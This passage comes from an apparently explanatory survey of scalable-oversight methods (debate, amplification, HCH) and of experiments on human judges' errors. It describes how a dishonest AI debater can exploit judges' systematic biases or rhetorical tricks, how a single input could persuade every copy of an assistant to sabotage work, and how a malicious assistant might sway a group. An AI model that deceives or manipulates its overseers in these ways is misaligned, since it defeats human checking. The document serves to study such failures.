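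Once the judge gets 15 of the 60 papers wrong, no majority is left. In a five-level argument, systematic errors on one in 1,024 supporting leaf questions can reverse the main verdict if they fall in the worst places. Irving's limit on the fraction of questions that people get wrong has the same problem.

Alice also writes the sub-claims, so she has some control over where the errors fall. She could support a false claim about caffeine with dozens of studies that lost half their participants, knowing that the reviewer doesn't consider this a flaw, and her argument would look very stable. Charlie Steiner raised a similar worry about prover-estimator debate in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. If people rate claims as probable because they sound positive, Alice can word her sub-claims to sound positive. Irving replied that such a bias can make the full process of human judgment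 unsafe even before debate speeds it up, and called this a big issue.

### Correct arguments that fail the test

Li and colleagues defend the limit on ρ by saying that one should be "very suspicious" of a delicate argument that rests on fuzzy human judgments. *Avoiding Obfuscation* compares the limit to a precaution in science, where researchers who combine many studies often leave out each one in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

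When judgments are error-prone, a protocol loses little by rejecting an argument that needs many of them to all be right, because such an argument doesn't deserve much confidence. If a conclusion requires 100 independent judgments to be right, and each is right 99% of the time, all of them are right only 37% of the time. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf question to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

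But ρ measures only the structure of an argument, not the reliability of its parts. A mathematical proof that needs all of its thousand steps is still excellent evidence if a computer has checked each one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests using Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest. That would make many delicate arguments usable, provided that the precise parts can be separated from the fuzzy ones.

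Some important conclusions are harder to separate. An AI system may be safe only if ten safeguards all work, and judging each one may take expertise. The claim that the system is safe then has a ρ of 10 at that step, and 100 after two such steps. The claim that at least one safeguard fails has a ρ of only 1. The limit therefore makes it easier to establish a danger than to rule one out. This is a sensible bias for a safety test, but a company that can never confirm that a safe system is safe will be tempted to loosen the limit or skip the test.

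Alice can sometimes replace a fragile argument with a more stable one. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved in 2025 that taking majority votes gives a stable version whenever each claim a person can judge has enough independent evidence. Their proof relied on the original definition of stability. Under the corrected definition, votes don't reduce ρ, because the voters' mistakes are allowed to coincide. If each of n necessary sub-claims gets its own panel of unanimous sources, ρ rises from n to about 2n. Votes help only when the sources err independently, and the protocol doesn't check whether they do.

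Barnes commented on the same post that the original definition excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, and that the protocol did not solve the examples in her 2020 post. The corrected definition admits such arguments, but they take a great deal of work to check. She also thought the honest debaters in those experiments could plausibly have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

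Nobody knows how often debaters can make such arguments. Jacob Pfau proposed measuring this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in that case.

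## Errors in a tree of human judgments: amplification

In a debate, the judge follows one path through an argument, and a dishonest debater can try to steer that path to a question the judge gets wrong. Amplification has no such opponent, but its final answer depends on judgments throughout the tree, so a mistake can make that answer wrong even when no one is trying to exploit it.

### A person with assistants

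Christiano and colleagues model the person as a procedure, H, that splits questions and combines answers. H writes a sub-question, gets an answer from the current AI system, X, and repeats this a fixed number of times before answering the original question. H and the copies of X form a composite system, and X learns to predict its answers.

Having a person make all of these decisions would be expensive, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and produces training data in the person's place. H′ must keep learning because X's answers change during training, and H′ has to predict how the person would respond to the new ones.

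The hand-written algorithm that played H in the experiments made no mistakes and got correct answers whenever it asked for a basic fact. One task was to find the shortest route between two points in a network of 64 points. Across five such tasks, the algorithm answered between 6,000 and 24,000 requests, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. So a model can learn to split questions from relatively few examples when its teacher makes no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments do not show whether people can split real-world tasks.

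### Humans consulting copies of themselves

Paul Christiano described the ideal version of this process in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In his example, Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano considered HCH the best available way to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought it had plenty of problems.

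Some claims about HCH follow from its definition. Suppose Hugh always responds in the same way to the same question and sub-answers, and every sub-question is smaller than the question it came from, by some measure that can't shrink forever. Then the tree has a bottom, and the answers at each level determine the answers one level up, so HCH has exactly one answer to each question.

Without the second condition, the definition may have many solutions. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, any answer is consistent with the definition, because each copy repeats the next one's answer. A commenter, cousin_it, suggested a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that someone would have to rule out such bad solutions, and wouldn't count on a method to find the good one by itself.

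An error-free Hugh could also solve any problem in PSPACE, the class that debate reaches with an error-free judge. To decide whether a logical formula that begins "for all y" is true, where y is 0 or 1, he asks one copy about y = 0 and another about y = 1, and answers yes if both do. If the formula begins "there exists y" instead, he answers yes if at least one copy does. The tree needs one level for each variable.

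Nobody has proved any of the claims that would make HCH useful with real people: that people can split the questions they care about into pieces they can answer (an assumption known as factored cognition), that the answer at the top would be wise, or that training would produce a model that behaves like HCH. Christiano guessed that a tree of ten levels, in which each person had one day and ten queries, could start without calculus and reach general relativity, though he said most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years.

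Christiano also saw a conflict between making the system capable and keeping it true to the person's judgment. A Hugh who refuses to act on strange sub-answers is harder to mislead, but he gets less help from his copies.

### 364 small judgments

Suppose an expense report has 243 lines and the owner wants the exact total of the unreasonable claims. The owner splits the report into thirds, each third into thirds again, and so on until each question concerns a single line. The tree has five levels below the root, with 243 judgments about lines at the bottom and 121 additions above them, which makes 364 judgments. (The calculations about this tree are illustrations, not published results.)

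If each judgment has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99³⁶⁴ ≈ 2.6%.

One wrong judgment makes an exact total wrong unless another error cancels it, so an owner who is right 99% of the time would almost never get the right total.

If three people make each judgment independently and pass on the majority answer, that answer is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and the chance that all 364 majority answers are right rises to about 90%. With five people, that chance is 99.6%.

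The vote has to happen at every node. If three separate teams each work through the whole tree and vote only on the final total, at least two of them get everything right just 0.2% of the time, which is worse than relying on one team.

The gain shrinks quickly if the three people share some of their mistakes. In the table, each person still errs on 1% of judgments, but all three err together on part of that 1%.

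| Share of errors that all three people make together | Chance that all 364 majorities are right |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One tenth | 64% |
| Half | 16% |
| All | 2.6% |

Philosophers have discussed the same arithmetic for chains of reasoning. *Justification and the Growth of Error* (Roush, 2013) describes the accepted view that every additional step adds potential error, just as a conjunction becomes less probable with each added part. Roush points out that checking a proof or consulting an expert also adds steps, yet people expect these steps to make a conclusion more reliable. The vote in the expense tree raises the number of judgments from 364 to 1,092 and still makes the total far more trustworthy. The effect of a new step depends on whether it relies on the earlier ones being right or gives people a chance to correct them.

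### When a wrong node does not spoil the root

The 2.6% is the chance that every judgment is right, which can be much lower than the chance that the final answer is right.

Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students. Three separate lines of evidence support a yes, three more support each of those, and so on for five levels. Each person reports the majority of the three sub-answers, with a 1% chance of a slip. One wrong sub-answer doesn't change the majority unless a second of the three is also wrong, so the error rate rises only from 1% at the bottom to 1.03% at the top. The final answer is right about 99% of the time, even though the chance that nobody slips in any of the 364 judgments is only 2.6%. Nearly all of the risk comes from the person at the top, because no one corrects that person's slips.

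If only two of a node's three sub-answers support its conclusion, one mistake can reverse the result at that node. The stability limit in debate measures this sensitivity to error.

A person can also catch a wrong sub-answer by checking it. In Christiano and colleagues' shortest-route task, H asks for the next point on the route, then tests whether a direct link leads there. If there is no link, H returns a question mark instead of a distance. To choose the next point, H compares two candidates, rejects any without a direct link, and keeps the closer one if both pass. These checks replace many wrong answers with better ones, or at least show that something has gone wrong. They work well for routes because testing a link is much easier than finding the shortest path. There may be no equally easy way to check a judgment that a trial is well designed.

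### The error added by imitation

In amplification, a trained model, X, replaces the people who answer sub-questions in the tree, and it also makes mistakes. Christiano and colleagues found that X was always less accurate than the composite system it was imitating. The composite system was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than X was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct answers from X at once.

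If the person never errs but imitation spoils 1% of the composite's answers at each level, the probability of a flawless result is again 2.6%. If the person and the imitation each add 1%, the probability falls to about 0.07%. Replacing the person with a majority of three raises it only to 2.3%, because the model's error enters after the vote. These figures assume that errors are independent and that any wrong sub-answer spoils the result.

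Errors can do less harm in actual training. If 99 out of 100 similar training answers are correct, a model that gives the most likely answer can learn to ignore the occasional error. Training also continues at the easier levels, so errors there can keep shrinking. In the experiments, accuracy on the shallowest questions quickly approached 100%.

Voting is less effective against the mistakes that remain, because copies of one network tend to fail on the same questions. Asking three copies therefore gives much less protection than asking three people who tend to make different mistakes. This is a particular concern with H′, a single model that replaces every person in the tree. If H′ has learned to skip a check, it may skip it at every node.

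### Voting when several answers are good

Christiano treats random failures and reliably misleading inputs as separate problems. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines many copies of himself working together. Each is normally corrigible, here meaning honest, helpful and willing to follow the user's instructions, but one day in a million it might feel an irresistible urge to "watch the world burn". **Reliability amplification** is the task of combining such copies into a more dependable group.

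In Christiano's model, an assistant is good on every input, except that with a small probability ε the group gets a malicious one instead. His proposed method draws three assistants. They talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

With ε = 1%, two or more of the three assistants are malicious only about 0.03% of the time, and the group can do little about that case. Exactly one is malicious about 2.9% of the time. If the good assistants can't tell whose proposal is bad, they choose it a third of the time, and the overall failure rate is still about 1%. Any ability to recognize good proposals lowers that rate. But in a tree with three sub-questions per node, errors roughly triple from one level to the next. To offset this, the vote has to cut the failure rate to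 a third, so a lone bad proposal can win no more than about one time in ten.

A majority vote works well for a sum, because everyone who adds correctly gets the same number. But many decisions in a tree have no single correct answer. Christiano describes a case with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each assistant picks at random. Three assistants will usually propose three different answers, and if they can't judge one another's proposals, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%.

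Splitting a question raises this difficulty at every node. One person might divide the expense report by month and another by department, so their sub-answers can't be compared line by line. If each of the three voters follows their own plan all the way down, the five-level tree needs about 199,000 judgments instead of 1,092. The voters can avoid this by agreeing on one plan before anyone answers the sub-questions. Christiano's scheme needs something similar for longer tasks, because if the group follows one assistant's plan and that assistant fails halfway, the others can take over only if they understand the plan.

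Voting makes the group more reliable but less capable, because it takes time that the assistants could have spent on the question. Splitting questions has the opposite effect. Christiano hoped that the group could vote enough to cancel the errors added by splitting and still gain capability overall. He thought this plausible but far from certain. It also depends on the assistants having similar abilities, because a malicious assistant much cleverer than the other two could talk them into its proposal.

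### Inputs that mislead every copy

Redundancy fails when the input itself causes the mistake. If a clever argument persuades one copy of Christiano to sabotage the work, it will persuade every other copy that sees it. He calls such an input an attack, and the task of making a group harder to attack than its members is **security amplification**.

A consistent human error can spoil amplification's answer even when no debater steers anyone to it. The owner who misreads the German hotel's "1.250" as €1.25 will do so at every node where that receipt appears. An amplification tree for the exact total includes every line, so the total will be wrong every time.

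The proposed remedy is to divide the input so that nobody has to judge the misleading whole. "How much is this receipt for?" could become three questions: which country issued the receipt, how people there write thousands, and what number the printed characters stand for under that rule. The owner might answer all three correctly with a reference book. But someone has to think of asking about the country, and amplification has no Bob to point out the problem. The person who writes the sub-questions doesn't know that the format matters, so they have no reason to ask about it unless a general rule tells them to check number formats on every receipt.

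Christiano's argument for the general case uses a measure of how complicated a question is. Imagine a person who invents questions at random, and let μ(Q) be the probability of producing question Q. Its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

so a question that is hard to hit on by chance has a high complexity. Suppose the simplest attack on one person has complexity k_A, and the group can break any question down until all the pieces are simpler than that. Then no individual sees an attack, and the simplest attack on the group must be more complicated than k_A. A group made of such groups would be harder still to attack, and after enough rounds, perhaps no feasible attack would remain.

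To argue that sub-questions are simpler, Christiano assumes that half the time the random questioner invents a question and then picks one of its N sub-questions. The questioner is therefore relatively likely to produce a sub-question that could have come from many different questions. "When did this happen?" might come from a question about the Great Depression or the Spanish flu. The sub-question is guaranteed to be simpler if the original question accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that could have led to that sub-question. For N = 16, each sub-question has to leave out about five bits of information about the original.

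Several steps remain unproved. Christiano was sure that this definition of complexity was not the right one, and his argument depends on the simplest questions being safe. He suggested testing whether they are by having people answer randomly generated questions. Ten people spending 30 seconds on each question could answer about two million a year, and deliberately looking for suspicious questions would make the search more efficient. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain no attack, but not 10³⁰. This puts the complexity of the simplest attack between about 27 and 100 bits.

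Splitting everything into tiny pieces also destroys some abilities. Wei Dai gave the example of a translator who learned French from experience and can't explain how. If nobody may look at a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may be left with advice such as "Consult an English-to-French dictionary". Christiano accepted this loss and asked whether the weakened group could still reason its way to any level of intelligence, but he had no proof that it could. He later concluded that meta-execution, his main method of splitting, in which each person sees only small parts of the input and of the reasoning, could not provide security by itself.

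The group can go wrong even if every answer is sensible. One person might work out what the user wants, and another which action best achieves it. Together they may produce a plan that overrides the user, although neither intended to.

### A trial with film reviews

William Saunders and colleagues at the research organization Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can jointly tell true claims from false ones.

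An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with short quotes. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Participants saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence. The procedure rejected the main claim if any step failed.

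The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with an average of 4.2 steps each and at least four participants per step. Participants did no better than chance without evidence. With the full arguments, the best scoring rule accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%.

That figure makes the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the rule after seeing the data. The rule rejected a step if roughly the lowest estimate fell below 23%, so it depended on the most doubtful participant instead of the majority. Using the median estimate and a threshold of 75% gave an accuracy of 55%. Arguments with sub-claims did not clearly outperform arguments that went straight from quotes to the main claim.

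Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and voting can reduce this kind of error. They also tended to believe what they read, and on average they rated false claims more than 50% likely to be true. Under a third scoring rule, the procedure accepted nine false claims. In eight of them, participants had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", but was describing immature adults. Remarks scattered through the review made their ages clear, but no short quote could. More participants would not have helped much, since they would have seen the same misleading quotes. Ought suggested letting the second expert explain what was wrong instead of only quoting the review.

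The experiment is small, and Ought's own employees wrote the arguments. Participants also evaluated arguments that experts had already split up, which is easier than splitting up the arguments themselves. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* applies a similar separation to language models. A model writes sub-questions, answers each in a fresh context and combines the answers.

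### Debate when the full tree is missing

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski asked what would be left of debate if people can't split hard questions all the way down. In the comments, Rohin Shah distinguished two versions of the assumption that they can. Amplification needs the strong version, in which the person can find a good way to split any question. Debate needs only the weak version, in which a suitable tree exists and the person can check each step of it, leaving the debaters to find the tree.

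Demski wanted to assume less than either. He supposes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it, and that every bad defeater has a defeater too. His judge is easy to fool at first. If an AI system calls its proposed delivery route "peaceful" or "democratic", the judge might approve it without checking the distance. But the judge can correct the mistake once someone explains it well enough. For the misread hotel receipt, the defeater is a short explanation of how Germans write numbers.

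In his version of debate, the judge rules on the merits of each statement as it is made, without assuming that either debater is honest. A debater who convincingly refutes the previous statement gains one point, and the debater who made that statement loses two. Conceding loses no further points. If a false refutation fools the judge but the opponent then exposes it with probability r, the liar's expected gain is 1 − 2r. Lying therefore raises a debater's expected score if the opponent exposes fewer than half of such lies. With a penalty of only one point, the expected gain would be 1 − r, so lying would raise the expected score whenever the lie had any chance of going unexposed.

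The extra rounds here correct the judge instead of helping the judge decide harder problems, so Demski claimed only that this debate could handle problems in NP, whose solutions a person can check directly.

Shah's main criticism was that a clever debater might also be able to find a convincing but false objection to every true argument. If so, nothing in the game separates honest play from dishonest play, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable outcome. The two-point penalty could even discourage honest play, because an honest debater who expects a false reply to fool the judge may prefer to concede to a lie. Demski accepted this and withdrew most of his case for the scoring rule. His remaining hope was that honest objections are easier to find than convincing false ones, so that training might settle into honesty before the debaters learn to lie well.

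Shah also conceded a point. He had argued that Demski's assumption implies the weak version of factored cognition, and Demski replied by asking what Plato had for lunch on a certain day. "Fish" may be the true answer even though no argument could establish it. So even if every bad argument can be rebutted, a true answer may have no good argument for it.

The judge in Demski's version can be wrong at first about almost anything, as long as real explanations change the judge's mind more reliably than false ones. An experiment could test whether people meet this condition by giving judges true and false objections to the same correct answer.

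Another commenter worried that a judge who can't trust the claims deeper in an argument will get few good answers to questions with very long explanations. Demski suggested training the debaters on questions the judge can handle, then freezing them and letting the judge consult them while the next generation trains on harder questions. This would rebuild the tree one level at a time, and each generation's judge would inherit whatever mistakes the previous debaters still made.

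## What experiments show about human judges' errors

Experiments with people can test Demski's hope that true explanations change a judge's mind more reliably than false ones. They can also help to choose between the formal models by showing whether people's mistakes are random, depend on presentation, or are shared by most judges.

Researchers have found signs of all these patterns. They have barely measured how often people misjudge the small questions on which the theorems rely.

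### Early debates with human judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while human debaters quoted from it. The judges were right in 84% of debates. With a single consultant, who argued for a wrong answer half the time, they were right 74% of the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the debaters were language models, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no arguments to read.

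Both papers examined why judges reached wrong verdicts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the wrongly judged debates. The dishonest debater exploited a false intuition in 29%, and rhetoric or style swayed the judge in 8%. In the later study, most wrong verdicts in debates were largely the fault of the debater with the correct answer, who usually picked poor quotes.

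To find out whether a judge's error is random or systematic, an experimenter has to compare many people's verdicts on the same debate, because a description of the error isn't enough to tell. Missing an argument sounds like a random error, unlike a false intuition, but a second reader might miss the same argument because it sits in the middle of a long paragraph.

### Rhetorical tricks in detective stories

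Liu and colleagues, at Brown University, came closer to doing this in October 2026. They used four short mysteries with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the scene, argued its case and replied to the other, and neither was allowed to invent facts.

Four of the 68 debates contain no deliberate trick. In the other 64, one side's argument and reply use one of four tricks:

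- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps tying its case to facts from its opening speech.
- **Verbosity:** it uses more words and adds another supporting reason.
- **Fallacies:** it relies on faulty logic, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon:** it uses legal or technical language that adds nothing.

Each trick supports the true accusation in half of its debates and the false one in the other half. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without seeing the original story and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

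People chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when that side used a trick, and 49.7% of the time when its opponent did. Half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002), is the study's main estimate of how far a trick shifts choices towards the side using it. The estimates for separate tricks range from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. Only about 75 people saw each trick, so none of these estimates is statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could easily be chance. The study therefore supports the claim that such tricks work on average, but it doesn't show developers which one to guard against.

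The 8.6-point figure also depends on how Liu and colleagues selected the debates. They first showed each manipulated debate to six language models, and kept it only if at least one model switched from its verdict on the original debate to the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. Human verdicts played no part in this selection, so the figure is a fair estimate for these 64 debates. It is probably too high for an ordinary attempt to impress people with jargon, because the screening discarded attempts that changed no model's verdict. But it may be too low for a debater trained against human judges, which could make thousands of attempts and learn from each verdict, whereas the screening stopped at the first version that passed.

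The fitted logistic curve puts the strength of a trick, βb in the notation of the Boltzmann-rational model, at 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.60. The table applies this value to judges of different accuracy. (The calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the trick adds the same amount to the perceived gap in every debate.)

| One judge, no trick | One judge, trick against the truth | Majority of 101, no trick | Majority of 101, trick against the truth |
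|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 46% | 84% | 20% |
| 60% | 51% | 98% | 58% |
| 80% | 74% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 86% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A trick of this size does limited harm when the truth has a clear advantage. It does the most harm when judges are only slightly better than chance, which is also when a developer would most want to rely on a large panel.

The participants were right only about half the time, with or without tricks. On average, the truth had almost no advantage, so the experiment can't show whether tricks overcome a real advantage. The curve also fits the debates without tricks poorly, predicting that the first side would win 61.0% of them. It won 70.8%, more than when it used a trick. Only 72 people judged the debates without tricks, so this high win rate may be due to chance.

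### A mystery that most people got wrong

Accuracy averaged about 50% but varied widely between stories. Among participants who explained their verdicts, 72% were right about a missing quarterback, 66% about a diamond necklace, 51% about a school trophy and 29% about a missing briefcase. Random error alone cannot explain the 29%, and a bigger panel would be more likely to get the briefcase story wrong.

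The necklace story shows how people can come to share a mistake. An innocent colonel had worn a suit with large pockets, and the culprit's heels had left marks in the carpet. Only two of the 13 people who reasoned mainly from who had the opportunity to take the necklace named the culprit, compared with 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence. Asking "Whose shoes made these marks?" would probably have helped more than asking ten more people for a verdict. But relying on physical evidence did not always help. In the quarterback story, people who did so performed slightly worse than the others.

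It isn't clear why the briefcase misled so many people. The true accuser always spoke first in the two stories with the highest accuracy and second in the other two. Liu and colleagues report this as an effect of speaking order, with 63% accuracy when the truth came first and 41% when it came second, but the figures could be the same if the second pair of stories was simply harder. The six language models did no worse on the unmanipulated versions of that pair, which weakly suggests that order mattered to people. Swapping the speakers for half of the judges would balance out an order effect but would not make a misleading story any clearer.

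Participants were poor at noticing the tricks. When asked after their verdict, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported some bias, compared with 49% of those who had read an unmanipulated one. The 30% who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. This may mean that noticing a trick protects people from it, or that people tend to describe the side they have just rejected as biased.

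### Judges who start with a false belief

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of them. In 448 debates, their accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. In 448 sessions with a single AI consultant, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

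When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of the judges who had started with the right one kept it. When the consultant argued for the right answer, 75% of the judges who had started with the wrong one changed their minds. A rough calculation from the published percentages puts the effect of hearing a single advocate, minus people's reluctance to change their minds, at about 0.56 in log-odds, and the effect of the answer being true at about 0.53, though the two groups of sessions involved different claims. These effects nearly cancel when the consultant is wrong, so judges who start with the right answer keep it only about half the time.

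Rahman and colleagues found that debate misled judges with mainstream views less often than a single consultant did. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. The study found no clear difference of this kind for sceptical judges.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each of 92 people chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. The debate corrected 19 people and misled four, raising accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In a separate group of 80 people, a single consultant corrected 16 and misled 18.

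Accuracy improved to 57.6%, but with 92 people that is still consistent with guessing. Accuracy also depended heavily on what people believed at the start. Those who correctly believed, for example, that supersonic aircraft exist were right 70% of the time after the debate, while those who held the corresponding false belief were right 44% of the time, up from 20%.

Carro and colleagues then grouped the verdicts of people who had read the same debate into panels of three. Overall, the majority was right 62.5% of the time. In panels where most members had started with the false belief, it was right only 41.7% of the time, and giving more weight to confident members raised this to 44.4%. Debate reduced this systematic error, but voting doesn't remove what remains.

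A developer could look for people who don't share the belief, or at least measure how strongly judges' errors coincide. *SLMJury* (2026), which studies language models as judges, gives a formula for panels whose members err together. If each of K judges errs with probability ε, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ̄ (unrelated to the stability limit ρ), the variance of the panel's error is

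ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ̄]/K.

If the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ̄, is 0.2, a panel of 101 judges is equivalent to about five independent ones. The best three-model panel in *SLMJury* scored 89.61%, barely above the 89.55% of the best single model. Nobody seems to have measured ρ̄ for people who judge debates, although the voting calculations depend on it.

A judge's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether the judge is right. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and confident people were slightly more likely to side with the debater who used a trick. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results differ.

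### Checking an answer that is usually right

People can also fail to catch an AI system's mistakes because they know it is usually right. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone, which looked like successful oversight. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the transcripts. On general-knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people who sent none did best.

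This suggests that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers, and the model is right on 75% of the rest. The pair then scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85%, even if the person catches none of the model's mistakes on the questions they can't answer themselves. When the questions are so hard that the person knows none of the answers, this strategy is only as accurate as the model. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, where prior knowledge did not help.

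Two experiments used questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, so their involvement made the answers worse. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

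In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions from the model to guide their research. Accuracy was 73% with this guidance and 74% without it. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from the model.

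These averages don't show the two rates that matter for oversight, which are how often judges accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If, for illustration, participants accepted 90% of the correct answers, an overall accuracy of 74% would imply that they also accepted about 74% of the wrong ones. Completeness would then be high, at 0.90, but the check would achieve little because so many false claims would get through.

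Participants also grew more confident in the model's wrong answers after doing their research. People who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in false answers as they learn more. Some participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model, which can be a good reason for more confidence because a wrong answer is easier to contradict than a right one. The guidance may have been part of the problem, since experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

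The experiment does not show what kind of error participants made. They all saw the model's answer before doing any research, so they may have looked mainly for evidence that supported it. Alternatively, the evidence they could find in 20 minutes may have been misleading even if they had not seen the answer. Adding a group that did the research without seeing the answer would distinguish these explanations. *Confirmation bias* also notes that its results apply to simple forms of assistance and provide little evidence about full debates.

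### Why a verdict does not measure a small judgment

The theorems require the error rate on leaf questions, which accuracy over whole debates doesn't provide. As an illustration, suppose judges reach the right verdict in 84% of debates, and each verdict rests on 11 small judgments with independent errors. The error rate per judgment is about 1.6% if all 11 have to be right, about 36% if the majority decides, and 16% if only one matters. Nobody knows which structure is closest to how judges reach their verdicts, and some wrong verdicts are the fault of debaters who picked bad quotes.

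The debates in these experiments also lack the features the theorems depend on. Judges read whole speeches and decided the main question instead of a single leaf question. Debaters argued for fixed statements and could not look for the claim a judge would find hardest. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore describe average cases, not worst cases.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) comes nearer to measuring small judgments. Its collection of correct and flawed solutions is mainly for testing language models, but the researchers also tested a few human experts. Three clinicians marked individual sentences of surgical reasoning as correct or flawed and explained the flaws. Their majority view matched the reference explanation for 33 of 39 flawed sentences, so it missed or misdescribed about 15% of the flaws. A single clinician identified the error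 in only 34% of flawed answers to medical questions the researchers had chosen for their difficulty.

Programmers assessing arguments about whether a piece of code was correct usually recognised the bad arguments, but identified the problem in only 60% of them. When the argument reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons, they identified the problem 26% of the time. Some of these failures may be disagreements about how to describe an error. Even so, 15% is far above the 0.1% or less that some stable-argument protocols can tolerate at a leaf.

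To measure leaf error properly, an experiment would start with small questions whose answer key is more accurate than the judges. If the key is wrong 1% of the time, the experiment can't detect an error rate of 0.1%. Recchia and colleagues offer about 4,000 labelled sentences from law, surgery and Lojban that could be a starting point. They leave out sentences on which the experts reached no majority, and a dishonest debater would probably look for those.

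Each question then has to go to many people, and to some of them more than once. Comparing the answers would separate variation within one person, disagreement between people, and mistakes that nearly everyone shares. Repeating a question is difficult because people remember their earlier answers, and disguising it by changing the details may make it a different question. Some participants should also see the evidence in a neutral form, while others see the same evidence written to favour the right or the wrong answer. This would give an estimate of b for individual questions.

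The number of different questions matters as much as the number of answers. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.01% requires about 30,000 answers, all correct. That takes 250 hours at 30 seconds per answer, or 10,000 hours if each answer needs 20 minutes of research. But if those answers covered only the same 300 questions, people could still be consistently wrong about 1% of all questions.

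Finally, the questions have to include some that debaters choose in order to win. An experimenter could let debaters study one group of judges and select or write questions accordingly, and could then measure the error rate of a new group on those questions. Repeating this for several rounds would show whether the error rate levels off or keeps rising. UK AISI has asked for related experiments, including trials of prover-estimator debate with human participants and tests of how much small changes to a protocol affect its outcome.
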